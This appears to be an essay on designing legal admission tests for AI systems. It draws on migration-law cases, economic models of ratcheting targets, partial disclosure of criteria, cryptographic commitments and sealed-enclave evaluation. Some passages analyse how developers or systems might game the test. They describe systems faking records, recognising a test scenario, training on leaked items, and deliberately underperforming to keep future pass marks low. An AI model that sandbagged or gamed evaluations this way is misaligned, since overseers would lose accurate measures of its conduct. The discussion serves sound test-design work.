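AI benchmarks show that a test can have a short useful life. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. By the foundation's measurements, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the standard set-up, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

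When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, the institute that runs the test, declared it saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

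A legislature could easily take longer than 14 months to pass an admission test into law. But both benchmarks measure capability, and a test of conduct may not saturate as fast. Saturation also matters less for an admission test. Developers use benchmarks to rank models, so a benchmark that every model passes is useless for that purpose. An admission test compares each candidate with a fixed requirement, and if all the candidates keep their promises, they should all pass.

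A sudden increase in high scores is therefore a reason to check the test, but not by itself a reason to raise the pass mark. The authority can test the systems on new contracts of the same difficulty to see whether they have improved or only learned the old ones. If their scores fall sharply, the old contracts no longer measure ability, and the authority can replace them without raising the pass mark.

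Growing capability can still spoil a test of conduct indirectly. A better-paid offer in month five might tempt a system built this year, but a later system might recognize it as part of a test. The panel would then have to make its contracts more convincing, even though the standard had not changed.

The panel can also make admission easier or harder without changing anything it has published. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent in a different set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Changing how much a candidate may store between contracts could alter the results as much as a new pass mark would. Any promise of stability has to cover the test conditions as well as the criteria.

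### Constancy and retroactive rules

Fuller's King Rex fails to make law in eight ways, two of which involve change. He makes retroactive rules, which apply to what people did before the rules existed. Later, when he finally has a clear code, he amends it so often that his subjects complain a law that changes every day is worse than no law. Fuller thought the two failures were closely related because both harm people who relied on the law as it stood. But he warned that if the law protected everyone who had relied on it from any change, it could never change.

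Raz asks only that laws be relatively stable. People need to know the law for long-term plans as well as for today's decisions. For example, someone starting a business that will take years to make a profit needs to know roughly what the tax rules will be. He doesn't object to short-lived orders, such as a police officer's signals to traffic, as long as stable general rules govern how officials give them.

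Raz's distinction between stable general rules and the particular rules made under them fits the layers of an admission test. A panel can change the contracts it uses in the test every week under a lasting, published rule for selecting them. Developers plan around the standard and the pass mark, especially if the criteria demand a long record of kept promises.

English courts protect some plans of this kind through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. A public authority that has made a promise or followed a settled practice must honour it unless the law requires otherwise or departing from it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. The courts decide whether a departure is proportionate.

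### Migrants who had already joined the programme

In January 2002 the British government launched the Highly Skilled Migrant Programme. Applicants needed 75 points for such things as qualifications, work experience and past earnings. Those who succeeded could enter for a year, apply for a three-year extension, and then apply for settlement, the right to live in the country permanently. To get the extension, they had to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to find work or start a business. From 2003 the official guidance included a question about how revisions to the programme would affect people already on it, and the answer began "Not at all."

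On 7 November 2006 the Home Office announced that applicants for an extension would have to pass a new points test, based on their qualifications and British earnings, and meet an English language requirement. The change took effect the next day and applied to people already in the country. Officials said the old test had let some migrants stay who were contributing little to the economy.

In *HSMP Forum Ltd v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), Sir George Newman ruled in the High Court that the government could not apply its new test to existing members of the Highly Skilled Migrant Programme, though he accepted that it could change the criteria for newcomers. If the old test was too weak, "it was the fault of the scheme", and the migrants had done everything it asked of them. The same would be true of a developer that had met an admitting authority's criteria honestly, but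 hardly of one that had gamed the test.

The government argued that the change was not retroactive because it did not affect each migrant's first permission to enter and applied only to those who chose to seek an extension. The judge replied that they had largely made that choice when they joined. By then many had given up jobs, sold their homes and moved their families.

The government also argued that the change affected very few people. It had refused 570 of 7,870 applications for extensions in about a year, and 260 of those would have failed the old test too. The judge thought this weakened the government's case, because if the change affected so few people, it was hard to see what the public gained by putting them through such hardship.

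A second dispute concerned the qualifying period for settlement, which the government had raised from four years to five in April 2006. The government argued that this merely delayed settlement. Mrs Justice Cox rejected the argument in the High Court in *HSMP Forum (UK) Ltd v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2009). The government's barrister had accepted that he would have to say the same about an increase to 10 or 15 years. She also found that an announcement in Parliament in February 2005 was not adequate warning, since the guidance published that April and October still gave the period as four years.

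The protection is narrower than these two victories suggest. Holders of ordinary work permits had challenged the same increase in an earlier case, *Ooi*, and lost. They had received no explicit promise, and the judge was reluctant to review a general policy that affected very many people. The claimants in *Niazi*, another case on the doctrine, also lost. As *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* explains, people who rely on a policy need substantial grounds to expect that it will continue for their particular benefit. In a dispute over jobs for foreign junior doctors, one judge in the House of Lords could not see how expecting a policy to stay the same could stop a minister from changing it.

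Sir George Newman also wrote that, when people joined, the Home Office could have reserved the right to change the conditions for extensions. An admitting authority could print such a warning on the first page of its criteria and avoid much of the legal risk. But developers would then know that the criteria might not last, and they would invest less in meeting them. If the authority did make a promise, the courts would probably treat the developer as the party entitled to rely on it, because a candidate has no standing to enforce anything.

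### Earned settlement

A similar dispute has arisen on a larger scale. In November 2025 the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* proposed making most migrants wait ten years for settlement instead of five, with shorter periods for high earners. The government intended to apply the new rules to everyone who had not yet settled when the rules took effect.

The UK government confirmed the ten-year starting point for settlement on 2 November 2026, after 204,667 responses to its consultation. Mahmood (2026), in *Earned settlement*, told Parliament as Home Secretary that migrants had gained settlement almost entirely by spending time in the country and should earn it through contribution. She kept the five-year path for some groups, including care workers who had earned £25,000 a year in the work their visas required. Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law's *Earned Settlement* (2026) reports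 a government estimate that more than 500,000 people will qualify later than under the current rules.

The general reforms were not yet law in early December 2026. According to Richmond Chambers' *Earned Settlement* (2026), the government had not published detailed transitional rules for most migrants. It was expected to start changing the Immigration Rules in December and to phase in the reforms during 2027.

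JUSTICE's *Why changes to earned settlement rules undermine Rule of Law* objects that most groups have no transitional protection. The charity argues that people who meet the existing rules will have to meet new ones or lose their lawful status. However, in its reply to MPs, printed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026), the government maintains that most of those affected can stay if they keep to their visa conditions, so the change affects when they settle.

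Mrs Justice Cox rejected a similar argument in 2009, but the migrants in that case had an explicit promise. A court would have to decide whether today's skilled workers had one too, or were more like the permit holders in *Ooi*. The number of people affected makes a judge more likely to favour the comparison with *Ooi*. In November, a group of visa holders was raising money for legal advice but had not brought a claim, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Skilled Worker Justice Alliance advances preparations for potential judicial review*.

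The prospect of change harmed people before any rule changed. Karen Bradley, chair of the Home Affairs Committee, wrote to the government that its delays had left many people unable to make major decisions because they didn't know if or when they could settle.

### What an unstable bar does to effort

A developer deciding whether to build a reliable system faces the same uncertainty. Suppose that admission is worth 100, that meeting the criteria costs 5 in each of ten periods, and that in each period there is a chance *m* that the authority moves the bar out of reach. If the developer has to commit the whole 50 at the start, complying pays when

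100 × (1 − *m*)¹⁰ > 50.

When *m* is zero, the developer spends 50 to gain 100. When *m* is 0.1, the expected gain falls to 35, so the developer does better not to try. The developer breaks even when *m* is about 0.07.

Gaming the criteria costs less than complying with them, so it remains worthwhile for longer. In the table, faking a record costs 10, while earning the same record through compliance costs 50. Both kinds of developer fail once the criteria change.

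| Chance of a move in each period | Expected value of admission | Net result for an honest developer | Net result for a gaming developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +50 | +90 |
| 0.05 | 60 | +10 | +50 |
| 0.1 | 35 | −15 | +25 |
| 0.2 | 11 | −39 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | −47 | −7 |

If *m* is between about 0.07 and 0.2, only the gaming developers apply. An authority that keeps raising its pass mark to keep out fakes may therefore drive away the honest applicants first. Renewing the contracts has the opposite effect, because only the gaming developers' preparation becomes useless.

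A developer loses less if it can stop as soon as the criteria change. With *m* at 0.1, its expected cost falls from 50 to about 33, and complying is just worthwhile again. This assumes that the developer learns of the change at once and has not committed any of its remaining spending, which is unlikely if it has paid for a long training run.

### Targets that rise with performance

Soviet planners often based a factory's target on its output the year before, so a manager who beat one target could expect a harder one. Many managers responded by producing less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

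Future pass marks matter to a company with many candidates in preparation and to a system whose rights depend on regular reviews, but not to a candidate that passes once and never returns. Suppose that each extra point a system scores at a review earns it rights worth 2 but raises the mark by half a point at each of the next five reviews, and that meeting each point on the mark is a burden of 1. The extra point then adds a total burden of 2.5, so the system does better to hold back. Reliable systems would therefore have a reason to hide how reliable they are, and the authority would set its next mark using scores that were too low.

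*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) describes a case in which a late surprise produces more effort. A principal wants an agent to complete a task and knows how long it will take, but the agent does not. The principal does best by first disclosing information that makes the agent optimistic that the task is easy. If the task is hard, the principal reveals this only once the agent has done enough work to be close to finishing. The agent then completes a task that it would have refused at the start.

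Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 100 and each period of work costs 5. The easy task takes 10 periods and the hard one takes 25, so the hard one costs 125 and nobody would knowingly begin it. An agent that thinks the two are equally likely expects a cost of 87.5, so it begins. After ten periods it learns that it has the hard task. The remaining 15 periods will cost 75, which is less than the prize, so it continues and ends up 25 worse off than if it had never started. The early disclosure matters because an agent that thought the chance of an easy task was only one in five would have expected a cost of 110 and stayed away.

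The task in this model is equally hard throughout, and only the agent's knowledge of it changes. An authority that copied the scheme would have to know its real criteria and withhold them until developers had spent too much to turn back. It might get more reliable systems, at least until developers learned to expect it. But it would be relying on developers' commitment, of the kind that the High Court thought the Home Office should respect, and developers would have good reason to distrust whatever it published next.

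### Rules for changing the rules

**Notice.** Developers need warning of a new standard or pass mark, in the document they use. The British migrants got one day's notice in 2006. But warning people of a change encourages them to act before it happens. Lewis Silkin's *Tactics For Dealing With The Earned Settlement Policy* (2026) suggests that people who are about to qualify take advice on timing their applications. AI developers could submit thousands of systems in the last month of an easy test. The authority can limit this by changing its contracts without notice, since an honest candidate doesn't need to know which contracts are coming.

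With fixed review dates, the authority could change its pass mark only at set intervals, such as every ten periods. A developer that starts just after a review can finish before the next one and faces no risk of a change. A developer that starts later knows when a change might come. Review dates also make a legislature return to the subject, which Rost feared would never happen with the American bans on AI personhood. The authority would need an exception for a serious fault in the test, and should have to prove the fault before using the exception.

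An authority can also change its pass mark according to a formula published in advance. Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026) notes that the earnings thresholds in the earned settlement plans will follow changes in tax thresholds. An authority might tie its pass mark to the number of contracts that a typical system handles. Such a formula creates much less of a ratchet as long as it doesn't depend on candidates' own scores.

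**Protection for candidates already in the process.** Keeping the old criteria for these candidates reduces *m* to zero, so complying is worthwhile again, but it also protects candidates that were gaming the old test. The authority should therefore guarantee the standard and the pass mark but not the contracts, so that every protected candidate still faces new ones. It also needs to define who is in the process. If registration is enough, a developer will register hundreds of unfinished systems to hold places under the old criteria, so protection should apply to a single system and end if the developer substantially retrains it. A time limit also helps. The British plans would let some skilled workers extend their visas under older salary rules, but only until 2035.

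This protection is hardest to defend when the authority finds that its old test was nearly worthless. On the grant view, it could keep its promise by giving candidates a provisional status that it can later revoke. On the recognition view, keeping the promise would mean declaring some candidates persons on evidence the authority no longer trusts. It would do better to retest them at its own expense and forbid their developers from deleting them in the meantime.

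The authority should also publish its reasons for each change, with the evidence behind them. The reasons should be specific enough for a developer to check and dispute, such as "Admitted systems broke 8 per cent of their contracts in their first year, although all of them had passed at 95". A reason like "Technology has advanced" is too vague because it would justify any change at any time.

### When the bar moves as candidates approach it

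Even with these protections, people may suspect that the authority is tightening the criteria because AI systems are about to meet them. Many of those affected by admission would gain from a refusal, including developers that want to keep their systems as property and workers who would compete with the systems. There is also a precedent in voter registration, where Louisiana's registrars began to apply their interpretation test widely when Black registration was rising.

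An authority that changes a criterion when AI systems begin to meet it may be acting in good faith. People often discover that a test is a poor proxy for a quality when something that plainly lacks the quality passes it. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was reasonable to conclude that good chess requires less general intelligence than many people had supposed. An honest authority will also find most of its mistakes when candidates begin to pass, because until then it has no admitted systems to observe.

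The authority needs evidence against the test other than the fact that AI systems pass it. If it reasons that AI systems can't be trustworthy, and that any test of trustworthiness they pass must therefore be wrong, no system could ever satisfy it, whatever the published criteria. Broken contracts after admission are independent evidence, and so is a sharp fall in scores on new contracts of the same difficulty. There may be no such evidence about tests of sentience, so suspicion of their results will be much harder to answer.

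Before the first candidate applies, the authority could publish the findings that would lead it to raise or lower the pass mark. Its record of changes would then provide some evidence of its motives. If every change made admission harder, that would look suspicious, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because gaming raises scores and so most honest corrections would also make admission harder.

The authority could also test any new criterion on people. If a third of adults failed to keep 99 out of 100 contracts under the same conditions, the authority could still require that rate for some commercial licence, but would find it very hard to justify requiring it for legal standing.

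## Publishing the standard and withholding the test

An authority that guarantees its standard and pass mark but changes the contracts it uses as test items without notice is already publishing part of its criterion and withholding the rest. This is an obvious compromise, because the test items are the part the public needs least and developers can exploit most. But it works only if the authority can keep the items from candidates and still convince outsiders that it isn't using the secrecy to cheat.

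### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to treat people. He imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only its own rules, and calls this "acoustic separation".

One of his examples is duress, a defence for someone who commits a crime under threat. If people know about the defence, they may give in to threats more easily. If there is no such defence, courts must punish people for yielding to threats that the judges might have yielded to themselves. If the rooms were sealed so that the public could not hear what judges were told, lawmakers could tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges to spare anyone who acted under duress.

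In an admission test, "Keep your commitments" is a conduct rule, and "Admit a candidate that performs 95 of these 100 contracts" is a decision rule. A developer that learns the decision rule may prepare its system only for those 100 contracts.

The duress example differs because, as Dan-Cohen remarks, nobody is likely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. A candidate that fails because of a requirement it never heard of has a real complaint. So the hidden part of an admission test may sample the conduct that the published standard requires, but it shouldn't add requirements. For example, the panel can keep secret which commitments it will check, but it can't also secretly require good manners.

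Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial acoustic separation, because some messages, such as those in law reports, are more likely to reach officials than the public. But a language model can train on law reports as easily as on newspapers, so technical language and obscure journals don't hide criteria from it. Dan-Cohen also wondered whether people could guess decision rules from patterns of outcomes, and what would happen when officials left office. Both problems affect secret admission criteria. AI adds another, since an official who drafts test contracts with a commercial chatbot may be disclosing them to a company that submits candidates.

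The authority can still separate the audiences by timing. A candidate whose weights the developer fixed in March can't have trained on a document published in April, though it could look the document up if it had web access. The authority can therefore withhold the items until the test is over, provided it can show afterwards that it didn't alter them.

Dan-Cohen limited his argument to criminal law, though *Counter-Revolution in Constitutional Criminal Procedure?* later adapted it to constitutional procedure. He concluded that telling officials and the public different things is compatible with the rule of law but not necessarily legitimate.

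### How much to release

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial disclosure can lead to more accurate decisions than full disclosure. In its model, candidates start with beliefs about which rule the decision-maker uses. The decision-maker then names a set of possible rules, which must include the real one, and candidates stop considering the others. Many ordinary disclosures work this way. For example, a lender might reveal how much weight it gives to income, list its most important factors, or state that it ignores race.

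Suppose an authority's rule uses two indicators, contracts and customer complaints, and admission is worth 100. (The numbers are invented.) A reliable system spends 10 on each indicator it prepares for, mainly to get used to the format. An unreliable system spends 40 to fake each one. The authority reveals that contracts count, and that the second indicator is one of three possibilities, which are complaints, record-keeping and dealings with other AI systems.

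| What the authority publishes | Indicators to prepare for | Cost to a reliable system | Cost to an unreliable system | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicators | 2 | 20 | 80 | Both |
| Contracts, and three possibilities for the other indicator | 4 | 40 | 160 | Only the reliable system |
| Nothing, so that any two of 20 indicators might count | 20 | 200 | 800 | Neither |

The unreliable system loses on average if it fakes contracts and only one of the three possible undisclosed indicators, because it spends 80 for a one-in-three chance of winning 100. Any announcement that makes developers prepare for between three and nine indicators separates the two systems in the same way. But the method works only if honest preparation costs much less than faking. If both cost the same, no announcement separates the systems. The authority also has to redraw the undisclosed indicator for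 each candidate, or developers will learn which one it uses.

Partial disclosure can also work by exploiting a false belief, which is harder to defend. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, rescaled here, honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200, and candidates with at least 190 are qualified. The real pass mark is 200. A candidate gains 100 from admission and loses 1 for each point it adds to its score. If the authority publishes the mark, every candidate above 100 raises its score to 200, and 45 per cent of decisions are wrong.

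Now suppose the authority announces that the mark is either 180 or 200, and candidates think 180 is nine times as likely. If the mark is actually 200, every decision is correct. An unqualified candidate with a score of 150, for example, raises its score to 180 and fails. The announcement was true, but the authority relied on candidates acting on the wrong number. This comes close to the entrapment that Raz objected to, and it would stop working once candidates learned what had happened.

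The best amount of disclosure also depends on whether wrong refusals or wrong admissions are worse. For tests with a single score and a pass mark at least as strict as the true standard, Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises wrong refusals, and that complete silence leads to no more wrong admissions than full disclosure does. Wrong refusals are especially serious on the recognition view, which therefore favours publishing the pass mark, while the case for silence is stronger on the grant view.

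Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume more cautious candidates, who change their features only if they will then pass under every rule the authority has named. They find that hiding the pass mark within a published range has the same effect as changing how hard the exam is to game, and can't raise the examiner's best possible accuracy. Naming several possible exams and using one of them can raise it. In a simulation with data designed to show this, accuracy rose from 88.4 per cent with one published exam to 94.5 per cent with two possible exams and 99.2 per cent with three.

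In another simulation, the burden on qualified candidates fell and then rose as the number of possible exams grew. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that moderate ambiguity usually works best. However, they simulated how candidates would respond, and a large developer with many systems can take more risk than their cautious candidates do. Their model also covers only one round of testing, whereas Shao and colleagues found that hiding the current rule can multiply an authority's mistakes over many rounds.

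### Sealing the rule before the test

If the authority withholds its test items, a refused candidate may suspect that officials changed them after seeing who applied. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The authority would use it in four steps:

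1. It puts the contracts, the scoring program and the pass mark into a file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's fingerprint before applications open.
3. It runs the test.
4. It later publishes the file and the random number, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a developer that knew everything in the file except a pass mark between 0 and 100 could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

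*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) recommends commitments as part of procedural regularity. People should be able to check that officials applied the same rule to everyone and set it before knowing whom it would affect. Commitments let them check both without seeing the rule at the time of the decision.

A commitment can't show that the rule is fair. An authority could seal a rule that refuses every candidate from a company with fewer than 50 employees, apply it consistently and reveal it on schedule. It could also publish fingerprints of 100 different rules and later reveal only the rule that suits it, so the law should allow only one fingerprint for each round of testing.

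*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions and hiding only the answers, so that a test can measure dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, without giving it away. Experts publish fingerprints of their answers, and a developer fingerprints its model's answer to see whether it matches. Because an attacker could fingerprint many guesses, Bricman suggests using a slow function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying 10,000 plausible answers would then take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores.

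Hashmarks therefore need exact answers that are hard to guess. The name of an obscure chemical meets that requirement, but whether a system kept a promise is a yes-or-no question, and anyone could guess the answer. Publishing the questions would also show developers which contracts to practise. Bricman acknowledges that his method can't ensure that a model answers honestly.

### Proving that officials applied the sealed rule

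A candidate that the panel refuses today gets little help from a file that the authority won't open for two years. A zero-knowledge proof could give it some assurance immediately, because it lets one party prove to others that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The authority could prove that the sealed scoring program, applied to the sealed record of the candidate's conduct, produces a score of 93, without disclosing any contracts. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system of this kind, in which anyone could audit secret records against secret rules and officials couldn't back-date an entry.

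Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how to prove facts about a hidden rule without a trusted intermediary. An authority might use this method to prove that its scoring program never reads the developer's name. But somebody has to think of each fact worth proving and state it precisely, and some facts, such as "the contracts don't favour systems of conventional design", would be very hard to put into mathematics.

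The proof also doesn't show that the record is accurate. If an official records a kept contract as broken, the calculation still works and the proof is still valid.

### Testing a system its developer won't share

The authority must also give the candidate the test items without showing them to the developer, and the developer may refuse to hand over its model's weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a pilot that addressed both problems. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an organisation that runs benchmarks. They believe this was the first use of this technology to protect one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark from each other.

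The model and the questions went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts its memory so the operator can't read it. Each side first checked a signed fingerprint of the software running there. The enclave then ran the test, released only overall results and shut down.

This protects the questions unless the software has a flaw or the chip manufacturer and the hosting company collude. In the pilot, Google's cloud service hosted a test of Google's own model. An admitting authority would do better to choose a host with no connection to the developer.

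A test in a sealed enclave also can't include a year of contracts with outside customers, and the candidate might infer from its isolation that it was being tested. Shutting the enclave down could erase everything the candidate had learned during the test. On the recognition view that would be a problem, so the authority would have to store the candidate's state securely.

### Reviewers, reasons and cleared advocates

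None of these techniques can show whether a contract is a sensible test of reliability. For that, the authority needs an independent panel to read the items before it seals them. If engineers and contract lawyers with no financial interest in the outcome approve the items, that is evidence that the items are reasonable, but the reviewers may miss the same flaws as the authority.

Officials can also write full reasons for a restricted audience. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) examines how the American government does this for classified national security decisions. The readers include later administrations and foreign allies. It argues that the practice constrains officials and improves their decisions, though only modestly. Such readers can notice a weak argument, but they don't know the candidate's side.

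*A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), which the House of Lords followed in *AF (No 3)*, helps show how much the affected party must be told. Britain had detained foreign terrorism suspects partly on secret evidence that only special advocates could examine. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this procedure for suspects who had received detailed allegations, such as meetings with named people at particular times and places. They could answer these without seeing all the evidence.

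The court found the procedure unfair to four others. The open case against two of them was mainly a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups. The other two knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. Special advocates couldn't make up for this without useful instructions from the suspects.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection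 authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

An AI candidate would receive comparable summaries only if the admission law required them.

### One admission from start to finish

The table follows a candidate through a test that combines these methods. The numbers and time limits are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Who knows what | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The authority publishes the standard (the candidate keeps its commitments), the indicator (its performance on contracts), ten kinds of contract and a pass mark of 95 out of 100 | Everyone knows all of this | Developers learn which kinds of contract to practise |
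| Sealing | Staff write 300 contracts and a scoring program, five independent reviewers approve them, and the authority publishes a fingerprint of each contract and of the program | Staff and reviewers know the contents | Anything they pass on |
| Registration | The developer registers a fingerprint of the candidate's weights, and a public draw then selects 100 contracts | The authority can detect a later change to the weights | Nothing about the contracts |
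| Test | The candidate works for outside customers for a year, on computers the authority controls | The candidate and the customers know the contracts they take part in, but the developer doesn't | Anything the candidate or a customer can report |
| Decision | The panel refuses the candidate with a score of 93 and publishes a proof of the calculation | The public knows the score but not the contracts | Very little, since the pass mark is already public |
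| Reasons | The panel describes the seven contracts it counted as broken | The candidate and its representative know the allegations but not the full records | The contracts include tempting outside offers |
| Appeal | A cleared advocate and a court examine the full records | The advocate and the judges know everything relevant to the case | The contracts discussed in the judgment |
| Release | The authority publishes the disputed contracts at once and the rest after two years | Everyone can check them against the fingerprints | All the released contracts, to later systems |

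Contract 37, one of the seven, is for a year of bookkeeping. According to the panel's summary, the candidate stopped work in month five and accepted a better-paid offer. The candidate tells its representative that the customer had released it from the contract a week earlier. The advocate searches the customer's messages and finds the release, which the scoring program had never read. The same customer had also released the candidate from another of the seven contracts. The court counts both as kept, which raises the score to 95, and the authority admits the candidate.

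The panel's proof was valid, because the sealed program did produce 93, but the record it ran on was incomplete. The appeal succeeded because the summary was specific. If the panel had written only "insufficient reliability", the candidate would have had no reason to mention the release, and the advocate might never have searched for it.

Because the candidate can't appeal in its own name and its developer may not want to, the law would have to provide for a representative independent of the developer. The authority also needs a separate fingerprint for each contract so that it can publish contract 37 without revealing the other 299.

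The test period is the weakest point. If a developer could learn every contract its candidates saw, five candidates with separate draws would reveal about 87 per cent of the 300 contracts. The authority would have to control what leaves its computers and keep writing new contracts.

### Objections to the design

Critics could say that the public must now trust a hidden panel instead of a hidden rule. A larger panel is harder to corrupt but more likely to leak. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. With five reviewers, the chance of a corrupt majority that could approve a rigged test is under 1 per cent, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one reviewer would sell the contracts. With nine, the chance of a corrupt majority falls to about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a leak rises to 61 per cent.

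The authority could show each reviewer only some of the contracts to limit what any one of them could sell, but fewer people would then check each contract. The objection is partly right, since someone must judge whether the test is sensible. Commitments and proofs do at least prevent the panel from changing the rule for a particular candidate or misreporting the calculation.

Another objection is that later systems will learn from released items. Trask and colleagues cite strong evidence from Xu and colleagues that benchmark data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they tested. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked test data inflates scores more in larger models. Memorising a released contract is useless if it is never reused, but a system could still learn the general style of the test.

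The authority could release a random tenth of its contracts early and keep the rest secret for longer. If 30 of the 300 contracts were faulty, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Outsiders could then demand a full review while most of the contracts were still secret. A rare fault would probably be missing from the sample, and a candidate that failed because of it would have to rely on an appeal.

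Summaries of reasons can also reveal thresholds. The best answer is to publish the threshold from the start, since Hikri and Rosenfeld's results suggest that hiding it gains little. A developer who is told "You needed two more contracts" then learns nothing new. Revealing the indicator is more serious. An explanation like the one suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might be "You would have passed if you had refused the outside offers." Varying the temptation from one contract to the next would make this explanation less useful to the next developer.

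Finally, secrecy makes it harder for honest developers to prepare their systems. In the example of partial release, the reliable system spent 40 on preparation instead of 20. But an honest system mainly needs to know the format, which the authority can show in practice contracts. The double-blind method already includes an optional step in which the two sides exchange mock versions of their material. On the recognition view, the authority should go further and make sure that no candidate fails for lack of practice, because being a person doesn't depend on rehearsal.

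Publishing the standard but withholding the test works much better for promise-keeping than for sentience, because the signs of sentience are already public. Even a cleared advocate who reads every record can't find a document that proves a candidate feels pain.

### Rules for governing secret law

In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, Rudesill (2015) finds that all three branches of the American federal government have produced secret law. He compares accepting, abolishing and reforming it, then proposes principles for governing it. These principles answer part of the worry about the panel.

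Rudesill's main principle is that public law is supreme over secret law. In the worked example, a customer's release ends a commitment under ordinary contract law, which therefore overrides a hidden scoring program that ignores the release. Rudesill also wants the government to notify the public whenever it creates secret law. A published fingerprint would give that notice, as long as the authority explained what it had sealed. He favours presumptive expiry and publication dates, which match the retirement and publication of contracts.

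Rudesill also calls for the executive to review its own secret law, and for Congress and a group of senior non-partisan lawyers from all three branches to have access to all of it. An admitting authority that followed this advice would let outsiders other than the five reviewers see the test, but each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.

He argues that the constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the norm against secret facts, but it isn't obvious whether an admission test contains law or facts. Donohue's *(Dys)Functional Secrecy* (2019) treats an interpretation as law once officials use it as a working rule. By that measure, the text of contract 37 is a fact, like the list of tax returns that officials will audit. But the instruction "Count a contract as broken if the candidate stops work early" is law, because it settles what the published standard means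 in practice.

If so, the authority should publish the scoring instructions and withhold only the contracts. A contract lawyer reading the instructions might have noticed, before anyone took the test, that they ignored releases. But a developer could read them and train its system to stay until the last day while doing careless work. The authority could then measure the quality of the work too, and it would have to publish that instruction.

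Rudesill's "Anti-Kafka Principle" forbids secret criminal law. It doesn't cover refusing legal standing to a candidate, even if the developer then deletes the system. His reviewers are officials who check the government for the public, and they don't represent the party the decision affects. A candidate that might be a person also needs someone who can act for it.
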